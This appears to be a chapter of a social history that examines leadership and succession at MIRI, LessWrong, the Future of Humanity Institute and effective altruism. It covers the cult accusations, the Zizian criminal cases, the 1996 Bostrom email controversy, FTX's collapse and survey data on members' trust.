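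Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in *Asterisk*, objected that its conclusion predated the technology it described. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected people to program advanced AI by hand, and for years he doubted that neural networks would achieve much. He has admitted that mistake. Collier wrote that the core of MIRI's argument stayed the same even after neural networks transformed the field. She added that systems trained on human writing absorb human values and ways of thinking, which could make them less dangerous than the argument assumes.

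A MIRI employee replied in an online discussion that the choice of technology had never been central. The employee argued that any system capable enough to do what people most want from it will be extremely hard to aim at human welfare, and that growing such a system makes this harder because its makers understand it less. Another participant answered that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than "everyone will die". An AI might, for example, reach an agreement with people, or have no goals of its own and work as a tool. The employee's reply is a reasonable defence of the claim that alignment is hard, but it is much weaker support for near-certainty about extinction, which also depends on assumptions about what a misaligned system would want and how completely it would win.

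The book also tied MIRI's public work more closely to its founder. Promoting it was the communications team's main task in 2025, and Yudkowsky and Soares were two of that team's roughly seven members. MIRI wanted to find more spokespeople (MIRI, 2025). Bourgon, Soares and the researchers on its technical governance team, rather than Yudkowsky, had held most of the meetings with policymakers and national security officials. The technical governance team studies questions such as whether an international body could monitor the computers used to train advanced AI, and its reports can be useful to an official who has never heard of Yudkowsky.

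### Asking for money

At the end of 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year and to have $10 million left. Its projected budget for 2026 was around $8 million, and it aimed to hold two years' spending in reserve, which left it $6 million short. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making body, offered to match the first $1.6 million from other donors. Producing and promoting the book had cost MIRI far more than it earned.

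MIRI raised $3.4 million, or 57% of its target, with $1.8 million from small donors and the full $1.6 million in matching money. Together with its expected reserves, this would cover about 20 months of planned spending, so the institute was in no immediate danger.

MIRI had warned for a year that it did not know how many supporters of its research would also pay for campaigning. The shortfall is some evidence that their trust did not automatically extend to the campaigning, although an ambitious target would also explain it. Some potential donors wanted more information than MIRI gave them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one asked for a list of recent projects with their costs and results. A MIRI employee answered that the institute valued the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one at length, and that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product would be right to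 give it less. An organization can raise money this way for as long as enough people trust its judgement. Such funding is closer to the gifts that, in Weber's account, support a charismatic leader's early disciples than to the steady income that comes with routinization.

### MIRI in the debate of 2026

By 2026 many more people shared MIRI's concerns about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders questioned Yudkowsky for a video in March, and Yudkowsky appeared in the documentary *The AI Doc*. MIRI started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and issued memos for policymakers. One memo collected statements by Chinese officials to show that China was willing to discuss international rules on AI. Another covered an internal OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in geometry without human help.

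In the autumn, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning and company employees called for a slowdown, MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun. It also published a statement by staff member Aaron Scher, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on the institute's behalf. In MIRI's early years, its position was more or less whatever Yudkowsky had written. Publishing a statement written by an employee and endorsed by three leaders is a modest step towards an institutional voice, although Yudkowsky was still one of the three.

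### LessWrong under new managers

Yudkowsky withdrew from LessWrong much more completely than from MIRI. He stopped posting on the site regularly in the early 2010s. Other popular writers left for their own blogs, including the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who started Slate Star Codex in 2013. The software aged, spam and quarrels drove people away, and by 2016 many former regulars thought the site was finished.

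In 2017 a small team led by Oliver Habryka launched a new version of LessWrong, which replaced the old site the following year. The team wrote new software, moderated discussions and picked out good posts for wider attention. It gave more weight to the votes of users whose contributions were highly rated. It also started an annual review, in which users vote on which posts at least a year old have held up. These rules let users identify good work without relying on the site's founder, and the site again became a main venue for arguments about AI safety. MIRI posted its 2025 fundraising appeal there.

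Raymond Arnold, who helps to run the site, described how succession tends to go in community groups. A founder with energy and vision hands over to a capable ally. When the ally leaves, somebody reluctantly steps in to keep the group alive, but it is much diminished. Arnold had thought that organizers had a duty to train a successor, but he now wondered whether the second generation should close the group when they leave.

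LessWrong, by contrast, declined while nobody had clearly succeeded Yudkowsky, and recovered under people who redesigned it and did not try to write like him. They had advantages that few successors have. Newcomers could still read the Sequences, and growing interest in AI would probably have brought some readers back under almost any competent management. Running a forum is also easier to hand over than the role of the person whose judgement it was built on. MIRI's managers have never had the chance to redesign their institute similarly, because its founder is still there.

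### The charge that the community is a cult

Coxon's resignation made many people curious about who was behind the warnings of extinction, and several critics answered that it was a cult. The harshest account, *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026), describes the field's intellectual centre as a sex cult started by "a fan fiction author", and everyone else in AI safety as in effect a smokescreen for it. Gyges quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as Roon, who also used the phrase "sex cult" about Yudkowsky's circle. In the same exchange, Roon called Yudkowsky a good man and one of the most powerful philosophers of the century. Roon's remark is an opinion and does not establish that there was any coercion.

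Duncan (2026) compares the community to a religion in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. In December 2025 nearly 500 people met in a Berkeley music hall for the Secular Solstice, a ceremony Arnold invented in 2011 for 19 friends in a New York apartment. There were readings and a choir of 28, and the chandeliers went out one by one. At the darkest point Arnold told the audience that he did not think they were going to make it. He has described his role in the community as "village priest". Duncan also points out that the community's friendships, marriages and feuds run through the organizations that now ask for the public's trust.

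There is little dispute that the community is close-knit and has rituals and revered texts, since members describe much of this openly. The same is true of many churches and some political parties. The word "cult" usually implies more, such as control over members' private lives, serious consequences for leaving, and obedience to a leader.

The evidence on obedience does not support Gyges's claim about AI safety as a whole. Gyges cites a February 2023 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Altman wrote that he had interested many people in the subject, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The post is strong evidence of influence, but OpenAI went on to build the kind of system that Yudkowsky wants governments to ban. Because his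 most powerful readers do the opposite of what he asks, Yudkowsky has very little authority in Weber's sense.

Yudkowsky had already answered the charge in general terms in 2007, in "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult", one of the Sequences. He argued that any group with a noble aim will slide towards conformity and hostility to outsiders unless its members constantly work against it, and that neither good intentions nor a belief in rationality will protect it. Bourgon made a related promise for MIRI in 2024, when he wrote that it should drop any "stereotypical" belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong. MIRI has kept that promise about strategy, and it has published a colleague's dissent. Critics such as Collier would reply that its central belief never changes.

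Ozy Brennan, a longtime rationalist, conceded part of the criticism in *Asterisk* in 2025, writing that the community had produced several small groups with very strange beliefs and harmful habits. Brennan put some of the blame on the promise in the Sequences that people could learn to think far better than others and help save the world. That promise attracts some people who want a teacher to complete the transformation for them, and a small, isolated group can provide one.

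### Leverage Research and CFAR

Yudkowsky did not lead these smaller groups. Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011, and it recruited from the same circles in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members studied psychology partly by practising techniques on one another, and many of them lived and worked together until the original group broke up in 2019. In 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member, published an account alleging lasting psychological harm and a controlling atmosphere. Anders replied in a public letter, expressing sympathy for people who had had bad experiences there and promising more openness about the past.

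CFAR was a more conventional organization that taught at residential workshops, where participants examined their own habits and beliefs. Duncan reports that former participants in some of the community's psychological workshops have called them coercive. Both organizations worked with people in person, applying ideas about reasoning to their inner lives, and a group leader who sees recruits every day can have a much stronger hold on them than a writer whose essays they read.

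### The Zizians

The most serious case concerns a group that outsiders call the Zizians, after Ziz LaSota, a computer engineer who moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the rationalist and effective altruist movements. LaSota's associates reject the name and do not regard themselves as a group with a clear leader. Salamon tried to keep LaSota out of a CFAR programme because of LaSota's strange beliefs and behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after more of its staff raised concerns. In 2019 LaSota and three others, some in robes and masks, protested at a CFAR retreat, and the police arrested all four.

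Investigators have linked the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. Two of the dead were themselves associates of the group. By autumn 2026 no murder trial had begun, and the main cases stood as follows:

- **The 2022 attack in Vallejo, California.** The landlord Curtis Lind said that a group of people had stabbed him repeatedly. He shot and killed Emma Borhanian, an associate of the group. Prosecutors charged two others with trying to murder him and, under a state rule about deaths that result from a serious crime, with murdering Borhanian. Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025) covers the suspension of proceedings against one of them, Suri Dao. The trial is now due in January 2027.
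- **The deaths of Richard and Rita Zajko in Pennsylvania at the end of 2022.** Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with two counts of first-degree murder in June 2026.
- **The killing of Lind in January 2025.** He had been due to testify about the earlier attack. Prosecutors charged a 22-year-old data scientist with murder and allege that he wanted to silence Lind. The accused dictated a letter to Yudkowsky from jail. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."
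- **The shootout in Vermont three days later.** David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate of the group, both died. Teresa Youngblut denied murdering Maland, according to WBUR's *Zizians group member pleads not guilty to murder and other charges* (2025), and the Justice Department is seeking the death penalty. The court held its first hearing in more than a year in September 2026, on the exchange of evidence.

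Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. The federal case against her concerns guns (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, *Alaskan Individual Charged with Possessing Firearms and Ammunition as a Fugitive*). She pleaded not guilty in November 2025, and in March 2026 the judge agreed to have experts assess whether she was fit to stand trial. Early that year, WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reported that seven Zizians were in jail in three states. One of them was freed on bail in February (Whittle, 2026).

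People who blame the wider community can point to shared ideas and personal contacts. LaSota was a keen reader of LessWrong and of Yudkowsky's novel, and Bauckholt became interested in the community after a CFAR event in 2019. The group also drew on timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in a 2010 paper for the institute. Roughly, under the theory, an agent should choose as though its choice also determined what accurate predictors expect it to do. If blackmailers can foresee that someone will never pay, they gain nothing by making a threat, so that person should refuse even when paying once would be cheaper. LaSota's circle took this to mean that they must resist whatever they considered morally wrong and never give in.

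That differs greatly from what the paper recommends, and many thousands of people have read the same essays and novel without hurting anyone. The group had broken with the community years before most of the deaths. CFAR had excluded LaSota, and an anonymous rationalist coined the name "Zizians" in a public warning that called the group a cult. No prosecutor has accused anyone at MIRI or CFAR of involvement in the killings.

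The committee's decision to overrule Salamon supports the narrower criticism that a community that prides itself on hearing out odd ideas will find it hard to tell an eccentric newcomer from a dangerous one. CFAR was slow to act on its own staff's warnings, and when it did act, it could ban LaSota only from its own events. Nobody could expel her from the rationalist community, which has no membership list, and she went on recruiting from it.

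## Nick Bostrom and the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute belonged to the University of Oxford, which employed its staff and controlled its accounts. MIRI, by contrast, is an independent charity, so its board could give Yudkowsky a title to match his influence. Bostrom ran the institute from 2005 until the university closed it in April 2024. When it closed, he was still working and famous, and donors had given the institute more money than it managed to spend.

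### A protected place to think

Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had also studied physics and computational neuroscience, founded the institute with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. A small part of the gift paid for the institute's first three years. Anders Sandberg, one of its first researchers, recalls in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that it began with three salaried researchers besides the director. Until 2016 it got about 60% of its money from Martin's school at Oxford, 20% from private donors and 20% from Amlin, a reinsurance company. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers who all relied on the same models of catastrophe might all fail together, and the work on this was useful but some way from what Bostrom had founded the institute to study.

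Bostrom's main subject was existential risk, meaning anything that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its potential. In 2009 he began a book about such risks, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller. Much larger donations followed. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second was the largest donation Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. Just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff.

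Researchers at the institute had unusual freedom. Nobody had to teach, and the pressure to publish in journals eased as funding improved. There were few planning meetings, and researchers spent much of the day arguing in front of whiteboards. Contracts lasted two or three years, which let Bostrom take a chance on odd candidates. Sandberg guesses that about 30% of them were offered an extension.

Bostrom guarded his time carefully. He arrived in the afternoon and worked into the night. Tanya Singh, who held several senior administrative jobs at the institute, told the journalist Tom Ough, for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that she knocked on Bostrom's door only seven or eight times in five years.

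Some of the institute's best ideas came from people other than Bostrom. In a 2010 paper, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that when experts calculate a tiny risk, the chance that they have made a mistake can matter more than the risk they calculated. Suppose a safety report puts the chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the Earth at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the report is badly wrong and the risk is really one in 10,000. The possible mistake alone contributes a risk of one in 10 million, which is 100 times the report's figure. A student can learn this in an afternoon without meeting Bostrom. Ord also wrote the institute's other widely read book, *The Precipice*, published in March 2020.

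### The quarrel with the Faculty of Philosophy

Ough reports that by then the institute was larger than its host faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told him that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, whereas the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

The institute and the university each had complaints about the other. An administrator at the institute invented a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it. A donor offered to pay for worldwide Covid-19 forecasts, but the project needed outside software engineers, and taking the money through the university proved too difficult. The university criticised the institute's staff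 for using Gmail and for travelling without risk assessments. The faculty once discovered it was paying monthly charges on a guest's SIM card that nobody at the institute had cancelled.

The conflict then moved through these steps:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty. Several staff members said relations worsened after that. |
| Late 2020 | The institute could no longer hire or raise funds freely, though the faculty occasionally agreed to exceptions on hiring. |
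| 2021 | The institute moved to Trajan House, which it shared with effective altruist charities. Its largest team left the university. |
| August 2021 | Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created its training programme for young researchers, resigned. |
| June 2022 | Singh left. The number of staff had fallen back to its 2017 level. |
| Late 2023 | The faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. |
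| March 2024 | A university IT worker told the researcher Lewis Hammond that the institute was closing and that he had to return his computer. |
| 16 April 2024 | The institute closed. |

Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the restrictions were meant to stifle the institute. They may be right, but almost all the evidence comes from their side. Timpson declined to be interviewed, and Oxford answered Ough's detailed questions with a general statement. *Asterisk*, which published his history, receives money from Open Philanthropy, the institute's largest donor. Sandberg says that much of the 2018 grant went unspent partly because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring. The faculty might have imposed the freeze because it was too small to manage such a large institute, rather than because it wanted to destroy it.

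People who admired Bostrom also blamed him. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once ran the institute's administration, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom said it set the institute back by about a year. At the institute's request, Open Philanthropy bypassed the faculty and asked the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but this also went badly. Sandberg concedes that he and his colleagues "did not invest enough in university politics". These critics wanted the institute to survive, which makes their criticism more convincing than an opponent's would be.

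### The email

In 1996 Bostrom, a 23-year-old student, wrote to a mailing list for Extropians, people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. In a discussion about offensive ways of speaking, he gave the example of a sentence saying that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and said he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He denied disliking Black people, but used a racial slur to describe how others would interpret his words. By his own account, he apologized within 24 hours.

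Émile P. Torres found the message more than 26 years later. Torres had once supported longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, but had become a critic of it. Bostrom's work had helped to inspire the view. Bostrom heard that someone was searching the archive and published the email himself on 9 January 2023. *Apology for an Old Email* called it disgusting and said that it did not represent his views, "then or now". He blamed unequal education, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive capacity. He wrote that whether genes also contributed to differences between groups was a question for people who knew more about it. He said he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening.

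Much of the anger was about the apology. One former member of the institute told Ough that it was "insensitive". Torres and other critics took the apology and the email as evidence that longtermism was rooted in eugenics. The College Fix reported that a university representative condemned Bostrom's views "in the strongest terms possible" and announced an investigation. The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* (2024) reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, condemned his "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words".

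Effective altruists argued about Bostrom's apology on their online forum. *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* criticized him for sounding as though he "might still hold these views today to some degree". In the comments on *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, however, a reader who identified as Black and Nigerian said the affair had slightly raised their opinion of him because he had not compromised his intellectual honesty. *I support Bostrom* defended him, but a sympathetic reader replied that if this was the best apology he could honestly have written, it counted against him as a "grand strategist for humanity".

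The university suspended Bostrom during the inquiry and forbade him to contact his colleagues. On 10 August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, according to an excerpt of the decision that he published. He then returned to his duties.

### Whether the email closed the institute

The dates suggest that the email did not cause the institute's closure, which came 15 months after the email surfaced. The freeze began more than two years before anyone outside the old mailing list was discussing the email. The largest team had gone by the end of 2021, and by the summer of 2022 the institute had lost most of its recent growth. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his 2025 book, Ough adds that staff held a session in 2019 on what might destroy the institute, and that many of them suggested some form of trouble with the administration.

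Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had anything to do with the closure and was told that it had not. The university told him it was closing the institute because it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage it. Oxford has not contradicted this. Its public statement, quoted in the LessWrong post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers but gave no reason for the decision. Both Bostrom and Oxford had reasons to prefer an administrative explanation, so the dates are better evidence than either account.

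The email scandal cannot explain the freeze, but it could still have made the institute harder to save. For seven months staff could not get a clear answer about the institute's future, because the university would discuss it only with the director, whom it had suspended. Their reputation was already suffering from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a leading effective altruist donor. The inquiry had cleared Bostrom before the faculty decided not to renew the contracts, which makes the decision look less like a punishment, but clearing him did not oblige anyone to keep his institute. Only the faculty's records could show how much the scandal influenced it in those last months.

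### What outlived the institute

The team that left in 2021 is now the Centre for the Governance of AI. It began in 2017 as a programme under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, on the reasoning that companies and governments might not use a technical solution to AI safety even if one existed. It left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and has done well as an independent organization. Leaving saved the programme, but the institute lost its largest group of researchers when it could barely replace them.

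Sandberg says the institute always planned to take up neglected topics, show that progress was possible, and let them go once other people were interested. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already left to become the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which started in 2012. Another project became AI Impacts, which surveys experts about the future of AI. This is close to the dispersal that Mullins regarded as a mark of success, although Mullins's model does not require the original cluster to close.

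Individual researchers also took the work to other organisations. After a period at the institute, Jan Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Ord and some other former colleagues joined MacAskill at Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford with no ties to the university. Forethought's *Our research* includes a 2025 study of whether AI that automates AI research would set off a rapid acceleration. Sandberg went to the new Mimir Center in Stockholm.

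The institute's influence on these people is harder to establish. Ough thinks that others would have invented AI governance anyway, but later and with fewer trained people. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, told him that much of its research was low quality and perhaps even harmful. In her view, it treated AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers when it should have studied the institutions that produce all of them.

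Bostrom resigned from Oxford after the closure and told Ough that he had had enough of academia. He is now principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a non-profit he founded. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it was registered as a company in August 2023, so somebody had begun preparing an alternative before the faculty announced its decision on contracts. His 2024 book *Deep Utopia* is about what people would live for if superintelligent AI turned out well. While at the institute, Bostrom co-wrote a paper on the possible moral and political rights of AI systems, and he has more recently suggested that a "cosmic host" may have norms that human makers of AI ought to respect. In February 2026, LessWrong users were discussing his paper on the best time to build superintelligence.

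Journalists also still want Bostrom's opinion. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) covers the email and the closure in a single paragraph. His personal standing evidently did not depend on directing the institute, but he did lose the influence that came from being able to offer dozens of young researchers a salary and a desk at Oxford.

### A successor or a different home

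Senior staff considered keeping Bostrom as head of research and giving the management to a chief executive, but never did. Cremer called his leadership autocratic and thought his stubbornness suited a philosopher better than the head of an institute in a political setting. A more diplomatic manager, appointed before 2020, might have avoided some of the quarrels. But after the freeze, a new director would have faced the same faculty and had no more power to hire than Bostrom had.

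One piece of evidence suggests that the faculty objected to the institute more than to its subject. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, promising big-picture thinking about AI with entirely new staff. Ough assumes the lab was a replacement, but Oxford has not said so.

The Global Priorities Institute is a better comparison. It belonged to the same university, studied how to do the most good, and published in ordinary academic journals. Ough cited it as proof that a similar body could survive the faculty's bureaucracy. It also managed a succession. The economist Eva Vivalt took over from its founding director, Hilary Greaves, as she explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. Yet the institute now gives its dates as 2018–2025. According to Open Philanthropy, some of its money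 had come through an outside charity, so it did not rely only on the university's accounts. It may have closed for different reasons, but an orderly handover and a conventional academic style were not enough to keep it open.

The case for a different legal home is stronger, because the Centre for the Governance of AI tried one and flourished. But the Centre was a single team working on a subject that donors and governments increasingly cared about. The Future of Humanity Institute's mix of philosophers, biologists and futurists might have found independence harder. Bostrom's staff were also reluctant to give up the Oxford name. They explored joining one of the colleges and held talks with the Faculty of Physics. Some suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the move to physics, but Ough offers no evidence beyond their suspicion.

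An endowed chair like Galton's could have protected Bostrom's own post, though not the 40 or so jobs around it. Martin, who argued for the institute on his visits to Oxford, had been its best protector there, but he died in 2013. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when he could have left with most of his researchers and a willing donor. By the time the staff were seriously looking for another home, many of the people they wanted to move had already left.

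## Effective altruism after Sam Bankman-Fried

Effective altruism supplied many of the Future of Humanity Institute's donors and staff. Unlike the institute, which depended on a single university that could close it, the movement consisted of dozens of separate charities, funds and student groups, and nobody could shut it down. The movement's worst crisis came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken billions of dollars from its customers. He was the movement's most famous donor but had not founded it.

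### From a pledge to a movement

The moral argument came from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who wrote in 1972 that anyone who would ruin a pair of shoes to save a child from drowning in a pond should also give money to save children far away. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to put this into practice. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities (Forlini, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026). 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, followed in 2011 (Quillette, *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, 2023).

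In February 2012 Ord, MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson launched the Centre for Effective Altruism as an umbrella organization for both groups. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* treats the launch as the formal start of the movement. The founders and their colleagues had voted on the name a few weeks earlier, and supporters soon adopted it for themselves.

Most of the money came from the United States. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two former hedge-fund analysts, had founded GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities did the most good per dollar. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, worked with GiveWell on how to give away most of their fortune, a partnership that grew into Open Philanthropy. The Oxford philosophers therefore never controlled the movement's largest source of funds.

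Effective altruists have a method that anyone can learn. They compare problems by asking how important and neglected each one is, and how much difference extra work would make. Suppose solving a problem would save 100,000 lives, donors now spend $10 million on it, and doubling this would solve a tenth of it. The second $10 million would save 10,000 lives, at $1,000 each. If donors were already spending $1 billion, another $10 million would raise the total by only 1%. If progress stays proportional to the percentage increase in spending, it would save about 100 lives, at $100,000 each.

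Researchers can measure much of what they need to estimate how much good malaria work does. For AI risk in the 2010s, it was obvious that few people were working on the problem, but the size of the danger and the value of more research were guesses. Newcomers had to rely on the guesses of people they trusted.

### The donor everyone had heard of

Bankman-Fried was studying physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he had lunch with MacAskill in 2012. MacAskill persuaded him to "earn to give", or take a well-paid job in order to donate more. The critic Émile Torres retells the story in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Bankman-Fried went to a Wall Street trading firm, worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and then started his own trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX in 2019.

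Torres objects that earning to give excuses people for working in firms that MacAskill had called immoral. But by 2022, 80,000 Hours was advising against seriously harmful jobs even when the salary would pay for large donations. After FTX collapsed, MacAskill pointed to passages in which he and Ord had rejected the idea that good ends justify harmful means.

Early in 2022 Bankman-Fried set up the FTX Future Fund, which Beckstead ran and MacAskill advised. By September it had committed about $160 million. Bankman-Fried's fortune, which *Forbes* had put at more than $20 billion, seemed to prove that earning to give worked, much as victories prove a warlord's charisma in Weber's account. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, calls him the movement's "standard bearer", though he held no office in it and had contributed little to its ideas.

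In March 2022, MacAskill wrote to Elon Musk suggesting that Bankman-Fried might join him in buying Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" The exchange became public in a lawsuit over the purchase.

Bankman-Fried also took one part of the movement's reasoning to an extreme. A second million dollars adds much less to a rich person's happiness than the first, but it may save just as many lives when donated, so a donor has reason to take bigger gambles than a selfish investor would. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, and Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing round after round. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02. After ten rounds it is about 1.22 times what it was at the start, but the chance that anything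 still exists is about 0.12%. This reasoning doesn't justify gambling with other people's money, but it may help explain the size of the risks he took.

### The collapse and the money

FTX held money for customers who wanted to trade cryptocurrencies. Alameda was supposed to be an ordinary customer, but FTX's programmers had exempted it from the usual limits, so its account could fall billions of dollars below zero. Alameda spent other customers' deposits on investments, loan repayments, property, politics and charity.

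On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token issued by FTX itself. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, said Binance would sell its holding of the token. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

Bankman-Fried pleaded not guilty and testified that he had made mistakes but had not meant to defraud anyone. In November 2023, a New York jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. The judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. The judge put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, pleaded guilty, testified against him and received a two-year sentence.

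The managers of FTX's bankruptcy recovered much more than most people had expected, including about $1.3 billion from Anthropic shares that had cost Bankman-Fried's companies $500 million. Under the plan a court approved in October 2024, most customers would get about 118% of what their accounts had been worth on the day of the bankruptcy. But cryptocurrency prices had been very low that day. A customer with one bitcoin at FTX, then worth about $17,000, would get about $20,000 at a time when a bitcoin cost more than $60,000.

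Charities lost money as well. The Future Fund's staff and advisers, including MacAskill and Beckstead, resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. Effective Ventures, the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, later agreed to return about $26.8 million it had received from FTX. Zachary Robinson, who took over its American arm to deal with the crisis, wrote that core institutions had lost tens of millions of dollars and years of people's work.

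### What leaders had heard

Some leaders had heard bad reports about Bankman-Fried years earlier. In March 2023 *TIME* reported that people who left Alameda after a dispute in 2018 had warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy and that he refused to adopt ordinary business controls. MacAskill declined to answer the magazine's detailed questions while an investigation was under way. In 2024 he said he had known about the dispute but had not suspected fraud.

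The movement's leaders had heard concerns about Bankman-Fried from his former colleagues, and they did not need proof of a crime to stop recommending him. Nobody could have discovered the theft from FTX's customers in 2018, because FTX did not yet exist, and professional investors also missed the fraud.

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz, which found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures published only a short summary of these findings. The Charity Commission for England and Wales held its own inquiry and concluded that the trustees had acted properly to protect the charity's funds. Neither inquiry was meant to explain how the wider movement had come to trust Bankman-Fried. In 2024, Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the board of Effective Ventures' American arm, called for an external investigation of the movement's dealings with FTX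 and for the results to be made public.

MacAskill and Beckstead left the boards of Effective Ventures in 2023. Max Dalton resigned as head of the Centre for Effective Altruism that February, and Robinson took over the Centre a year later.

### What members and the public thought

Rethink Priorities, a research organization close to the movement, was already surveying effective altruists when FTX failed, so it could compare people who answered before and after. *EA Survey 2022* gives the results on satisfaction, and a smaller survey a year later repeated the question.

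| When people answered | Who answered | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Respondents to that year's survey | 7.26 |
| 2022 | All respondents | 7.16 |
| Late 2022 | Only those who answered after the collapse | 6.95 |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 398 people in the follow-up | 6.77 |

In *FTX community response survey results*, Moss and Sleegers (2023) found that satisfaction with the effective altruism community dropped at every level of commitment. They compared people with similar levels of commitment because the most committed members tend to answer surveys early, which could by itself make average satisfaction fall as later responses arrive. The 1,312 people who answered the questions about FTX in December 2022 rated their satisfaction, on average, 0.54 points lower than they remembered it being at the start of November.

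Members who answered the survey lost more confidence in people and organizations than in ideas. The crisis left 58% with concerns about the organizations that run the movement, 48% with concerns about the leaders of those organizations, and only 25% with concerns about the movement's principles. About 31% had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders, not counting employees of FTX and Alameda. This suggests that members' loyalty rested largely on ideas, although anyone who had already left in disgust was unlikely to fill in the survey.

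The follow-up, *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024), is harder to interpret because other things had happened in the year between the surveys, including a failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman. Satisfaction was lower than a year before, and 31% of respondents had stopped using the name "effective altruism" while still promoting its ideas or projects. Among the 304 people who gave reasons for dissatisfaction, 13% named FTX as a very important one, fewer than cited the movement's choice of causes (22%) or its leadership (20%).

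Few Americans had heard of effective altruism, even after Bankman-Fried's fall. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism* set a baseline by surveying 6,130 adults in April 2022. In October 2023, about 16% claimed to have heard of it, but the figure fell to 3% after a check on whether they knew what it meant, according to a post republished by The Nonlinear Library. The researchers saw no dramatic increase since 2022. Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse*, which surveyed about 5,600 adults in early 2025, put real awareness at 1–2%.

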